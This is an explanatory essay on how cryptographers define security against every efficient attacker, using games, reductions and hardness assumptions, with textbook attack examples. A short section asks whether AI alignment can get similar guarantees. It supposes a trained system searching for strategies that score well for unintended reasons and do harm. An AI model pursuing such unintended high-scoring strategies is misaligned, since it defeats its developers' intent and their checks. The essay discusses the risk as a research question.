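# Security against every efficient attacker, and whether AI alignment can have guarantees of the same form

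## Why cryptographers define security against every efficient attacker

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information from people who want to read it, forge it or tamper with it. Its oldest problem is how to send a secret message. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses it to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext), and the receiver uses it to recover the original. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have judged such schemes by proving that they are secure against every attacker with limited computing power, including attackers nobody has thought of yet, rather than by listing the attacks they survive. The proof assumes that some mathematical problem is as hard as it looks.

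### Design, break, repair

Cryptography was a craft until late in the 20th century, according to Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023). Before then there was very little theory, and nobody had a well-defined notion of a good cipher. Julius Caesar moved each letter three places along the alphabet, so anyone who learned the method could read his mail. The shift cipher makes the number of places a secret key, but there are only 26 keys, and an eavesdropper can try them all. A cipher that swaps letters according to a secret rearrangement of the alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, far too many to try by hand. But an eavesdropper can break it by counting letters instead of searching for the key, because the letter that replaces the most common letter of English becomes the most common letter in the encrypted message.

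In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) describes the classical routine roughly as finding a problem, devising a scheme, waiting for interesting attacks, and revising. *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) notes that the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had failed to break it.

Such failures are some evidence that a cipher is secure, and cryptographers still publish their designs so that others can attack them. But failed attacks show only what certain people tried with the tools they had. The attacker who matters comes later, studies the finished design and picks an attack to fit it. In the late 19th century, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. Resisting ninety-nine attacks out of a hundred gives little protection against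 an opponent who can choose the one that works.

Without a definition of security, people also could not agree on what counted as a break. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman had proposed a way to play poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton then pointed out that a player could easily compute one bit of information about a hidden card from its ciphertext. Lipton's attack did not decrypt the card, but one bit may be enough to reveal its colour, and a player who knows the colours of an opponent's cards has an unfair advantage.

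### Perfect secrecy and its price

A much stronger notion had been available since Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves the eavesdropper's beliefs about the message exactly where they were. In symbols, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m].

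If the eavesdropper thought "attack" twice as likely as "retreat" before intercepting the ciphertext, the same odds hold afterwards. Computing power does not appear in the definition because the ciphertext alone contains no information about the message, so more computation would not help.

The one-time pad achieves this. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, chooses a random key of the same length, and adds the two bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. The message 1011 with the key 0110 gives the ciphertext 1101. The same ciphertext would come from the message 0000 if the key were 1101. For each of the sixteen possible messages, exactly one key produces this ciphertext, and all sixteen keys were equally likely, so an eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which of those messages was sent.

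Perfect secrecy requires a key as long as the message, and the parties may use the key only once. If they use it twice, an eavesdropper can add the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two messages. No other cipher design can achieve perfect secrecy with a shorter key. Suppose that a cipher protects four-bit messages with three-bit keys. An eavesdropper with unlimited time can decrypt the ciphertext under all eight keys and get at most eight candidate messages. This rules out at least eight of the sixteen possible messages, so secrecy is no longer perfect. To send a one-gigabyte film with perfect secrecy, the two parties must first exchange a gigabyte of random key in secret.

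### What Goldwasser and Micali gave up

The argument against short keys also shows how the eavesdropper can attack, by trying every key. This is trivial with a three-bit key, but a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The eavesdropper can also guess a single key, which takes almost no computation and has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success against a 128-bit key. Every cipher whose keys are shorter than its messages is open to both attacks, so a definition of security that allows short keys has to tolerate them.

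Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, proposed a definition of secure encryption in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982). In the journal version, *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), they explain that by "impossible" they mean computationally infeasible. They require that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently work out about the message with the ciphertext, it could have worked out about as well without it. They describe this as a "polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's perfect secrecy. Unlike Shannon's definition, it covers only eavesdroppers with limited resources and allows them a vanishingly small gain from seeing the ciphertext.

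The requirement implies that encryption has to be random, which earlier designers had missed. Tate (2013), in *Security Models and Reasoning about Security*, gives a simple case. Someone answers a question with an encrypted "Yes" or "No", using a scheme that always encrypts the same word in the same way. An attacker who can get words encrypted, as anyone can when the encryption key is public, can encrypt "Yes" and compare the result with the encrypted answer. This reveals the answer however strong the cipher is.

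Goldwasser and Micali therefore encrypted one bit at a time and gave each bit many possible encodings. The receiver publishes a number N, the product of two secret primes. To send a 0, the sender picks a random perfect square in arithmetic modulo N (where only remainders after division by N count). To send a 1, the sender picks a random non-square of a kind that a quick test cannot distinguish from the squares. With the toy value N = 15, the sender encodes 0 as 1 or 4, and 1 as 2 or 8. The receiver knows that 15 = 3 × 5 and can therefore check which numbers are squares. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody else can do this efficiently when the secret primes are large, and they proved that an eavesdropper who learns anything from the ciphertext would refute that assumption.

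This paper played the pivotal part in turning cryptography towards definitions and proofs. Rogaway warns, however, that the usual story is simplified, and that Blum, Micali and Yao were doing similar work on random-looking numbers at nearly the same time.

### Putting numbers on "infeasible" and "almost never"

The new definition uses a security parameter, usually written n, which is a number such as the key length that sets the size of the scheme. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. Adding one bit doubles that number but hardly changes the honest parties' work. Tate points out that if the key length is fixed, every attack, even trying all the keys, takes at most a constant number of steps. It makes sense to ask how fast the attacker's work grows with n only if n can grow.

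Cryptographers count an attacker as efficient if it runs in probabilistic polynomial time (PPT), meaning that it may make random choices and its running time stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. At n = 128, n³ is about two million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. Trying every 128-bit key takes up to 2¹²⁸ steps. Albrecht estimates in the lecture slides *Definitions!* that 190 billion ARM chips (the processors found in most phones) running for a hundred years would manage about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. Even if testing a key took a single operation, they would cover only about one key in 270 million. Doubling n to 256 multiplies n³ by eight but squares the number of keys. Some cryptographers prefer to count steps outright rather than define efficiency by polynomial time.

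A probability ε(n) is negligible if, for every constant c, it is less than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. The chance of guessing an n-bit key, 2⁻ⁿ, is negligible. It is smaller than 1/n¹⁰ from n = 59 onwards, and it also falls below 1/n raised to any higher power, but at a larger n. 1/n³ is not negligible, although it is less than one in two million at n = 128.

Cryptographers use this odd-looking definition because attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in m attempts is at most m times the chance of success in one. An attacker that succeeds with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ per attempt therefore has at most about a 2⁻⁴⁴ chance of succeeding at least once in a million attempts. A PPT attacker has time for only polynomially many attempts, and a polynomial times a negligible probability is still negligible. But if an attack works with probability 1/n³, n³ independent attempts raise the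 chance of at least one success to about 63 per cent.

What remains is to measure success. An attacker who has to guess a secret bit is right half the time without looking at anything, so cryptographers count only what it achieves beyond that. In guessing games its advantage is |2 Pr[correct guess] − 1|, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an attacker that is always right. One that is right 51 per cent of the time has an advantage of 0.02. The vertical bars are there because an attacker that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is a very good attacker: one need only reverse its answers. (Tate leaves out the factor of two, and so gets half these values. It makes no difference to what counts as negligible.)

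### The four parts of a guarantee

In these terms, a complete security claim is that every PPT attacker has negligible advantage in this game. That is, for every PPT attacker A there is a negligible function ε such that A's advantage at security parameter n is at most ε(n), for all n.

"This game" is a precisely specified experiment with two sides, a challenger and an attacker (also called the adversary). The challenger runs the scheme honestly and answers any requests the rules allow, and the attacker wins by meeting a stated condition. Cryptographers use different games for different purposes. The guarantee doesn't cover weaknesses that the rules leave out, such as a chip whose power consumption reveals the key.

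The phrase "every PPT attacker" specifies which attackers the security claim covers. The designer fixes the scheme before the attacker is chosen, so the claim includes attackers built specifically to defeat that scheme. It limits how long they can run but not what method they use.

Cryptographers prove security against algorithms that do not exist yet by using a reduction, an algorithm that uses any successful attacker as a subroutine to solve a problem that people believe to be hard. *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* (Bellare, 1999) describes the reduction as a "wrapper" around the attacker's program. The wrapped program solves the hard problem, so if no efficient program can solve that problem, no efficient attacker can succeed. The proof therefore does not have to list the possible attacks.

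The last part is the hardness assumption, the unproved statement that no efficient algorithm solves the problem on random instances. Goldwasser and Micali explained that they needed one because complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, could not yet prove that even one natural problem of the relevant kind was hard. They relied instead on problems in number theory that had resisted mathematicians' efforts for centuries.

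Katz and Lindell ask for much the same in three principles: an exact definition that covers both the game and the class of attackers, a precisely stated and preferably minimal assumption, and a rigorous proof. This approach is usually called "provable security", a name Bellare finds somewhat misleading because the central step is the definition, which proves nothing, and the proof shows only that the scheme is as secure as the underlying problem is hard. The uncertainty remains, but it now lies in a handful of problems that many people can study for a long time, rather than in thousands of separate schemes.

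An example from Bellare suggests that this approach helped in practice. Daniel Bleichenbacher found an attack on PKCS#1, a widely used encryption standard that web browsers relied on, in which the attacker submits ciphertexts and learns from the responses. RSA Corporation, which published the standard, switched to OAEP, a scheme by Bellare and Rogaway with a proof of security against all attacks of that type. Bleichenbacher's attack did not work on OAEP, although its designers had not thought of that attack when they wrote the proof. Victor Shoup later found a flaw in the proof, and other cryptographers had to repair it for the case that mattered. A guarantee against all attackers is therefore only as reliable as its proof, which may contain mistakes.

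### The question for AI systems

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. A developer can test a system against known failures and retrain it when a new one turns up. This routine resembles the one cryptographers followed before 1982 and has the same weakness. The weakness may be worse in alignment, because the system itself can search for strategies. Training is a search for behaviour that scores well on some objective, and a capable system also searches when it makes plans. If the developer blocks the known bad strategies, the search continues among the others, some of which may score well for reasons nobody intended.

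Such a system is a bounded optimizer, meaning that it looks for high-scoring strategies with limited computation. The developer would like a guarantee about every strategy it could find, for instance that it has only a negligible chance of finding one that scores well and does serious harm. To state that guarantee, someone would have to specify the game in which harm counts as a win, the limits on the optimizer, the hard problem that a harmful strategy would have to solve, and the reduction that connects winning the game to solving that problem. Cryptographers can specify all four for encryption, but it is not obvious that anyone can do so for an AI system.

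## How a game defines what counts as a break

Goldwasser and Micali required that a ciphertext give an efficient eavesdropper almost no help in learning about the message. Cryptographers usually test a scheme against that requirement with a game called IND-CPA, short for indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted.

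### The two-message game

Kamara (2017), in *A Brief Introduction to Cryptography*, sets out the game for a scheme with a shared secret key:

1. The challenger generates a random key and keeps it secret.
2. The attacker submits messages of its choice and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger picks a random bit b and sends back an encryption of m_b, called the challenge ciphertext.
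5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of m₀ and m₁.
6. The attacker outputs a guess b′ and wins if b′ = b.

Its advantage is |2 Pr[b′ = b] − 1|, and the scheme is IND-CPA secure if every PPT attacker has negligible advantage.

The attacker chooses the two messages because the designer cannot know what an eavesdropper already suspects. An eavesdropper may have narrowed the message down to "attack" or "retreat" before intercepting anything. The game also lets the attacker ask for encryptions because real attackers can often trick their targets into encrypting things, and if the encryption key is public, they can encrypt messages themselves. The two messages must have equal length because most ciphertexts reveal roughly how long the message is.

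A deterministic scheme, like the one that always encrypted "Yes" in the same way, loses this game every time. Suppose that under the challenger's key 0000 becomes 1011 and 1111 becomes 0110. The attacker submits 0000 and 1111 as its two messages, then asks in step 5 for an encryption of 0000 and receives 1011. If the challenge ciphertext is also 1011, the hidden bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The attacker is never wrong, because two messages with the same ciphertext would be impossible to decrypt. So Pr[b′ = b] = 1 and the advantage is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. (A shared-key scheme can escape without randomness if it keeps a counter, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.)

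A little randomness is not enough either. Suppose each message has 1,000 equally likely encodings. The attacker asks for q encryptions of m₀ and guesses 0 if the challenge ciphertext is among them, and 1 otherwise. Its advantage is 1 − 0.999^q, which is 0.001 for one request but about 0.63 for a thousand.

A scheme can also lose the game even if it is built from a secure component. AES, the most widely used modern cipher, scrambles 128-bit blocks, and cryptographers believe it does so securely. Applying AES to each block separately is the obvious way to encrypt a longer message, but it turns equal message blocks into equal ciphertext blocks. An attacker can submit one message with two identical blocks and another with two different blocks, then tell which was encrypted by checking whether the ciphertext blocks match. This gives it advantage 1 without requesting any other encryptions.

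### Hiding the message and hiding facts about it

In a more obvious game, called the one-way game, the challenger encrypts a random message and the attacker wins only by recovering all of it. *Codes and Cryptography* (Villar, 2015) ranks security in this game as the weakest of the definitions it compares. A scheme could hide 127 bits of a 128-bit message perfectly and send the first bit in the clear. An attacker can only guess the other 127 bits, so it wins the one-way game with probability 2⁻¹²⁷. But if the first bit means "buy" or "sell", the scheme is useless. In the two-message game, the attacker always wins by submitting two messages that differ in the first bit.

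The textbook version of RSA, a real public-key scheme, has this defect. It encrypts a message m as mᵉ modulo N, where N is a product of two secret primes and both N and e are public. If computing e-th roots modulo N is hard, nobody can efficiently recover a random m. But Kamara points out that the ciphertext reveals the message's Jacobi symbol, which is 1 or −1 if m shares no factor with N. Anyone can compute this symbol without knowing the primes. (Goldwasser and Micali had to choose their non-squares so that this test would not detect them.) Because e is odd, the ciphertext has the same Jacobi symbol as the message. With N = 15 and e = 3, the message 2 becomes 8, and both have symbol 1. The message 7 becomes 13, and both have symbol −1.

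Semantic security rules out every such leak at once. It compares the attacker with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that attempts the same task without the ciphertext. For every PPT attacker A there must be a PPT simulator S such that

|Pr[A(Enc(m), z) = f(m)] − Pr[S(length of m, z) = f(m)]| ≤ ε(n)

for some negligible ε. Here f(m) is the fact the attacker wants to learn, such as whether the message mentions a certain name, and z is whatever it knew beforehand. The inequality must hold for every distribution of messages, every z and every efficiently computable f.

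Goldwasser and Micali showed that this definition is equivalent to the two-message one, although it looks much more demanding. In one direction, let the message be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability and let f(m) record which. A simulator that sees only the length is right half the time, so under semantic security no attacker can do noticeably better, which is what security in the two-message game requires.

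For the other direction, the simulator generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, runs the attacker on the result and copies its answer. Suppose the simulator did noticeably worse than the attacker does with the real ciphertext. For example, suppose the attacker finds f(m) 70 per cent of the time from an encryption of m and 50 per cent of the time from an encryption of zeros. Someone could then beat chance in the two-message game by submitting m and the zeros, running the attacker on the challenge ciphertext, and guessing "m" if its answer equals f(m) and "zeros" otherwise. The guess would be right with probability ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6, an advantage of 0.2, which IND-CPA security rules out.

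Semantic security is closer to what users want, but the game is usually easier to work with in proofs. Neither definition requires encryption to hide the message's length. If "yes" and "no" produce ciphertexts of different lengths, the sender has to pad the messages before encryption to hide which one was sent.

### When the rules leave something out

In IND-CPA, the attacker can have messages encrypted but never sees anything decrypted. In practice, a receiver's responses can reveal information about the messages it decrypts, and Bleichenbacher's attack on PKCS#1 exploited this.

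A standard shared-key scheme can be secure in one game and broken in another. The sender picks a random string r, feeds it with the key into a function that produces a pad, adds the pad to the message bit by bit, and sends r along with the sum. Kamara proves that this scheme is IND-CPA secure if the function's outputs look random to anyone without the key. Now let the attacker also request decryptions of any ciphertext except the challenge itself. It submits 0000 and 1111. Suppose the hidden bit is 1, so 1111 is encrypted, and the pad is 0101. The sum is then 1010. The attacker flips the last bit to get 1011, which it may submit because the ciphertext is no longer the challenge. The decryption is 1110, and flipping the last bit back gives the original message, 1111. Had the message been 0000, the decryption would have been 0001. The attacker can always tell the two messages apart, so its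 advantage is 1, even though the proof of IND-CPA security is correct.

Cryptographers added decryption requests to the game in two steps. Naor and Yung allowed them only before the attacker receives the challenge ciphertext. This is CCA1, or the "lunchtime attack", named for an attacker who uses someone's computer during their lunch break. Rackoff and Simon allowed requests afterwards too, which gives CCA2, the version that defeats the scheme above. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (1998), Bellare, Desai and colleagues separated the attacker's powers from its goal and worked out which of the resulting security definitions imply which others. One goal is to change a ciphertext so that its message changes in a meaningful way, for example from x to x + 1. A scheme that prevents this is non-malleable. They proved that any scheme whose ciphertexts are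 indistinguishable under CCA2 is also non-malleable under CCA2. The implication fails under CCA1. A scheme's ciphertexts can be indistinguishable under CCA1 even though an attacker who makes no decryption requests can still tamper with them.

The CCA2 game lets an attacker decrypt any ciphertext except the one it is trying to break. This can seem artificial, because a real attacker with that access would probably decrypt that one too. Bellare and colleagues reply that this situation effectively arises when two parties use encryption to agree on a session key, and that the scenario shouldn't be read too literally anyway. The definition is meant to describe a tool that people can safely build into larger protocols. The designers of SET, a protocol for electronic card payments, needed such a tool because their protocol would have been incorrect with a scheme that was only IND-CPA secure.

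### Winning by forgery

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and others check it with a public one. The attacker has no hidden bit to guess, so the game needs another winning condition. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest supplied one in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (1988). They complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without specifying against what kind of attack, so they were not surprised when unforeseen attacks broke them.

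In the game for signature schemes, the challenger generates a public key and a secret key and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker then requests signatures on messages of its choice, and each request may depend on the answers to earlier ones. The attacker wins if it outputs a valid signature on a message it never asked to have signed. Guessing has almost no chance of producing such a signature, so the attacker's advantage is its probability of winning. More generally, *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) defines security to mean that the attacker's probability of success is very close to a target, typically ½ when it has to guess a bit and 0 when it has to produce something like a forgery.

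Letting the attacker request signatures is realistic, because a notary has to sign more or less whatever clients bring in. It can also determine whether a scheme is secure. In a scheme by Michael Rabin, the signer publishes a product of two secret primes, say 77, and signs a message by finding a square root of it modulo 77. Rabin proved that forging a signature on a given message is as hard as factoring for an attacker that sees only signatures on messages it did not choose. An attacker that can choose messages could square 2 and ask for a signature on 4. The square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75, and the signer does not know which one the attacker started from. If the signer returns 9, the attacker adds 2 and gets 11, which is one of the secret primes. If the signer returns 68, the sum is 70, which shares the factor 7 with 77. Two of the four roots therefore reveal the secret key,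 so a single request succeeds half the time.

Rabin's proof turned any forger into a factoring algorithm. An attacker that can request signatures can use the signer as the forger, and so can run that algorithm to factor. The same argument seemed to apply to any scheme with a proof of this kind, so people thought that no such scheme could withstand chosen-message attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one that does.

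They also settled how much the attacker must achieve. It could recover the secret key, sign any message without the key, sign one message picked in advance, or sign some message over which it has no control. They called the last of these existential forgery. In Rabin's scheme, an attacker can do this without requesting any signatures. It chooses 10 as the signature and squares it to get 100, which leaves remainder 23 after division by 77, so 10 is a valid signature on 23. A signature on a random number may be only a nuisance, but it counts as a win because the designer cannot know which messages will matter to later users, and a scheme that prevents existential forgery also prevents the more serious breaks.

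### Wins that should not count

Each of these games has a rule against moves that would defeat any scheme. Without these rules, an attacker could win by submitting two messages of different lengths, asking for the decryption of the challenge ciphertext, or presenting a signature it had just received from the signer. The definition would then be useless, because no scheme could meet it. A rule that forbids too much is also dangerous, because it can exclude a real attack.

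*Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* (Rogaway and Zhang, 2018) describes three ways to forbid a request in a game. The definition can cover only attackers that never make the request, count the game as lost if an attacker makes it, or have the challenger stop answering. How a rule is written can change which schemes count as secure. *Subtleties in the Definition of IND-CCA* (Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz, 2009) showed that cryptographers had several ways of forbidding decryption of the challenge and that, for public-key encryption, the resulting definitions were not all equivalent. One difference was whether the ban also applied to requests made before the challenge ciphertext existed.

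Rogaway and Zhang propose a test for which wins to discard. Any working encryption scheme has to decrypt its own ciphertexts correctly. If the attacker has had m encrypted and received c, then c must decrypt to m under every correct scheme, secure or not. The challenger should refuse to answer exactly when correctness alone fixes the answer and the attacker can efficiently work out that it is fixed. If the attacker can't work this out, the answer might give it new information. By this test, the versions with the broader ban disqualify wins that should count.

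### The gap between model and device

The challenger in these games is an algorithm that returns only ciphertexts, decryptions or signatures. A smart card also takes time, draws power and gives off heat. If the time a card takes for each signature reveals a different bit of a 128-bit key, the attacker has the whole key after 128 signatures. The security proof is still valid, but it assumes that the attacker can't observe the algorithm's running time. Goldwasser and colleagues limited their claim carefully, saying they believed the attack they defined was the strongest available to an enemy "restricted to using the signature scheme in a natural manner".

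Cryptographers can extend a game by letting the attacker request timings, much as they added decryption requests. They then have to specify what a timing reveals, and only measurement, not a proof about the game, can show whether a given card reveals more. Kamara sees little value in a proof whose model of the attacker does not match real attackers.

### Real and ideal worlds

A game needs a winning condition, and for many tasks it is hard to write one that captures everything people want. Suppose two parties each hold a secret bit and want to compute the exclusive or, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Two natural requirements are that the output is correct and that nobody learns more than the output reveals. Ran Canetti's tutorial on protocol security, whose first part appeared in Rajsbaum's *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23*, gives a protocol that meets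 both requirements but is plainly bad. The first party sends its bit to the second, which announces the result. The result is correct for the bits the parties used, and each party could have worked out the other's bit from the result and its own bit. But the second party sees the first bit before choosing its own, so it can choose the result.

Adding a third requirement could still leave some attacks uncovered, so the tutorial instead compares a protocol with an ideal world in which the task cannot go wrong. In that world, all parties give their inputs privately to a trusted party, which computes the results and returns them. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage in it than in the ideal world.

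To make this precise, cryptographers introduce an environment, an algorithm that stands for the rest of the world. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, sees their outputs, hears what the attacker has learned, and finally outputs one bit. The protocol is secure if for every PPT attacker against it there is a PPT simulator that attacks the ideal world, such that for every PPT environment

|Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real world] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal world]|

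is negligible. As in semantic security, the simulator shows that whatever the attacker achieved was available without the protocol's messages.

The exclusive-or protocol fails this test. An environment can show this by giving the honest first party a random bit and outputting 1 if the result is 0. In the real world, an attacker that controls the second party can copy the bit it receives and make the result 0 every time. In the ideal world, the simulator has to give the trusted party its bit without seeing the other one, so the result is 0 with probability ½. The probability that the environment outputs 1 therefore differs by ½ between the two worlds, whichever simulator is used.

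The ideal world may include weaknesses the designer is willing to accept. In the tutorial's version, the attacker receives its result first and can then stop the honest party from getting one, so a proof relative to that ideal world does not establish whether the protocol is fair.

### Combining proved parts

This definition still treats a protocol as if it ran alone. The second part of Canetti's tutorial, *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, gives examples of protocols that are secure when run alone but insecure when run alongside others. One example adds an instruction to a secure protocol by which two parties agree on a secret key. The instruction is to reply "yes" to a message that contains the correct key and "no" to any other. This addition is harmless when the protocol runs alone, because an attacker has only a negligible chance of ever guessing the key.

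Suppose the parties now use the key, 0110, as a one-time pad to send either "buy", encoded as 0011, or "sell", encoded as 1100. The ciphertext for "buy" is 0101. An attacker adds 0011 to it, obtains 0110, and submits that as a guess at the key. The reply "yes" reveals both the message and the key. If the message had been "sell", the guess would have been 1001 and the reply "no". The attacker therefore learns the message in either case, even though the one-time pad has perfect secrecy and the key exchange was secure by the earlier definition.

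The definition missed this because its environment communicates with the attacker only before and after the protocol runs. An attacker in a real network can take information from one protocol, use it in another and bring the answer back. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) therefore lets the environment and the attacker exchange messages throughout. The altered key exchange fails under this definition. The environment, which sees the key, can have the attacker submit either the key or a random string. The real protocol always gives the right reply, but a simulator that does not know the key can only guess.

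This stricter definition makes a composition theorem possible. Suppose someone proves that a large system is secure when it uses an ideal key exchange run by a trusted party. They can then replace every ideal key exchange with a real protocol that satisfies the definition, and the system remains secure, even if many copies of the protocol run at once alongside others that nobody had in mind.

The proof replaces the copies one at a time. Suppose an environment could distinguish a system with 100 ideal copies from one with 100 real copies, with a difference in probability of 0.1. Then at least one of the 100 replacements must account for a difference of 0.001 or more. We can then treat everything except that copy, including the other 99, as part of the environment. This larger environment distinguishes a single real copy from a single ideal one, but the definition allows only a negligible difference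 between them. The argument works only if the copies are separate, so protocols that share a secret key require additional theorems.

Some of the older games are strong enough for this. According to Canetti, universally composable encryption is essentially equivalent to security under CCA2, at least if the attacker must decide at the start which parties to corrupt, and universally composable signatures are essentially equivalent to the forgery game. Other tasks, such as commitment, are harder. A commitment is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope, in which one party fixes a value now and reveals it later. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties cannot have a universally composable commitment without outside help.

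Ordinary commitments exist, but they can fail in use. In one well-known scheme, a bidder commits to a bid x by publishing c = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public and r is random. A rival multiplies c by g, which gives a commitment to x + 1. When the first bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and the same r, and wins the auction by one unit. The scheme still met both of its security requirements, since the commitment hid the bid and the first bidder could not change it.

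Trusted set-up gets around the impossibility. For example, an authority can register each participant's public key after checking that the participant has access to the matching secret key. Under standard hardness assumptions, practically every task then has a universally composable protocol, but the participants have to trust the authority.

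## How the attacker's computing power is limited

A security claim covers every probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) attacker, but its strength depends partly on the order in which the designer, the attacker and the challenger make their choices.

### Who chooses first

The designer publishes the scheme before the attacker is chosen. The negligible function ε, which bounds this attacker's advantage at every n, is chosen after the attacker. The challenger draws the key at random only when the game starts, so the attacker may depend on the scheme but not on the key.

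The claim depends on the order in which the scheme, the attacker and the key are chosen. If the designer could choose the scheme after seeing the attacker, the claim would be nearly worthless, because the designer could, for example, answer an attacker that counts letters with a cipher that defeats letter counting. If the attacker were chosen after the key, no scheme would be secure, because one possible attacker has that key written into its program.

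Putting ε before the attacker, so that one negligible function has to cover all attackers, makes the claim too strong. Take a scheme with n-bit keys and an attacker that tries every key when n is at most 40 and guesses when n is larger. This attacker is PPT, because it never tries more than 2⁴⁰ keys, which is a constant. Its advantage is about 1 up to n = 40 and about 0 from then on, which is negligible. A second attacker searches up to n = 41, a third up to n = 42, and so on. At every n, some PPT attacker wins almost always, so nothing smaller than about 1 bounds them all. (A common negligible bound does exist if each attacker may exceed it at finitely many values of n.)

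The claim assumes nothing about the attacker's motive, so an algorithm that produces a forgery by accident still counts as a successful attacker. The attacker need not know any published attack and may use any method that an algorithm can carry out. Tate asks whether an algorithm can capture a person's judgement and intuition, and mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought is not algorithmic in the usual sense. Tate's practical answer is that modern ciphers are so complex that people have to automate their attacks anyway.

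### Why polynomial time

In letters written in the 1950s and classified until 2012, the mathematician John Nash saw the need for a limit on computation. LibreTexts' *Basing Cryptography on Limits of Computation* quotes his observation that an enemy could in principle determine a short key from very little ciphertext, but that the cipher could still be secure in practice if computing the key took long enough.

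A limit on the attacker's running time is hard to define by counting steps, because one step on one machine may be several steps on another. The lecture notes *Relaxing Security* give this as the reason for using polynomial time instead. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on one runs in polynomial time on all of them.

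A polynomial-time program also stays polynomial-time when it calls polynomial-time subroutines. If a program makes n² calls to a subroutine that takes n³ steps, the calls take n⁵ steps in total. Cryptographers rely on this whenever they run an attacker inside another program, as in the proof that the two-message game is equivalent to semantic security.

The drawback of defining efficiency as polynomial time is that the definition doesn't determine which attacks are feasible at a particular key length. An attack that takes n²⁰ steps counts as efficient, but at n = 128 it takes 2¹⁴⁰ steps, more than trying all the keys. An attack that takes 2^(n/4) steps counts as inefficient, but at n = 128 it takes 2³² steps, which a laptop can finish in seconds. The second attack takes fewer steps than the first for every n from 128 up to 766. A proof that no PPT attacker succeeds doesn't rule out the second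 attack, which matters to a user with a 128-bit key.

### Counting steps and queries

In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (2000, the full version of a 1997 conference paper), Bellare, Desai and colleagues compare considering only polynomial time to asking whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm but never how fast the algorithm is. They define security without asymptotic language. A scheme is (t, q, ε)-secure if no attacker that runs for time at most t and makes at most q queries (requests to the challenger) has advantage greater than ε. The time t includes the length of the attacker's program because otherwise the program could contain a table listing every key of a cipher next to its ciphertext for some fixed block, and the attacker could look up the key.

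Consider a scheme that uses a 128-bit AES key, and an attacker that tries to find the key by brute force. It obtains encryptions of a few messages that it knows and decrypts them under one candidate key after another until the results are right. If it tries 2⁸⁰ different keys, the right one is among them with probability

2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸,

or about one in 280 trillion. Suppose the attacker tosses a coin when the search fails. In a guessing game it is then correct with probability 2⁻⁴⁸ + ½(1 − 2⁻⁴⁸) = ½ + 2⁻⁴⁹, so its advantage is 2⁻⁴⁸. With 2¹²⁷ trials the advantage rises to ½.

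This calculation gives only a lower limit on what attackers can do, because a cleverer attack might do better in the same time. The upper limit is a conjecture. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, quote a version by Bellare and Rogaway, in which the attacker has to tell AES under a secret key from a random rearrangement of the 128-bit blocks. Its advantage, they suggested, is at most

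c₁ · t/2¹²⁸ + c₂ · q/2¹²⁸,

where t is measured in AES encryptions and c₁ and c₂ are constants, which Bernstein and Lange take to be small. In other words, nothing does much better than brute force.

Earlier work had ignored the number of queries, since an attacker that runs for t steps cannot make more than t of them. Bellare and colleagues count queries separately because an attacker can buy more computers but usually finds it harder to get its target to encrypt more messages. Some attacks need a lot of data and little computation. In the CBC method of encrypting long messages, for example, the sender adds each message block to the previous ciphertext block before applying the cipher. If two ciphertext blocks are equal, an eavesdropper can work out the sum of the two corresponding message blocks. Bellare and colleagues prove that with m encrypted blocks of l bits each, such matches contribute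 at most about m²/2ˡ to the attacker's advantage, even if the cipher is ideal, and that attacks come within a constant factor of this bound. For AES, with l = 128, the term reaches 2⁻⁴⁸ after 2⁴⁰ blocks, or about 18 terabytes. For DES, an older cipher with 64-bit blocks, it reaches 1 after 2³² blocks, or about 34 gigabytes.

### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

A uniform attacker is a single program that handles every value of n. A non-uniform attacker also receives an advice string of polynomial length for each n. The advice may depend on the scheme and on n but not on the key, and it can be any string, even one that nobody could compute in the lifetime of the universe. One reason to allow advice is that real attackers often face one fixed key length and can prepare for it. Because non-uniform attackers have this extra help, security against them is a stronger claim, and in some cases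 no scheme can achieve it.

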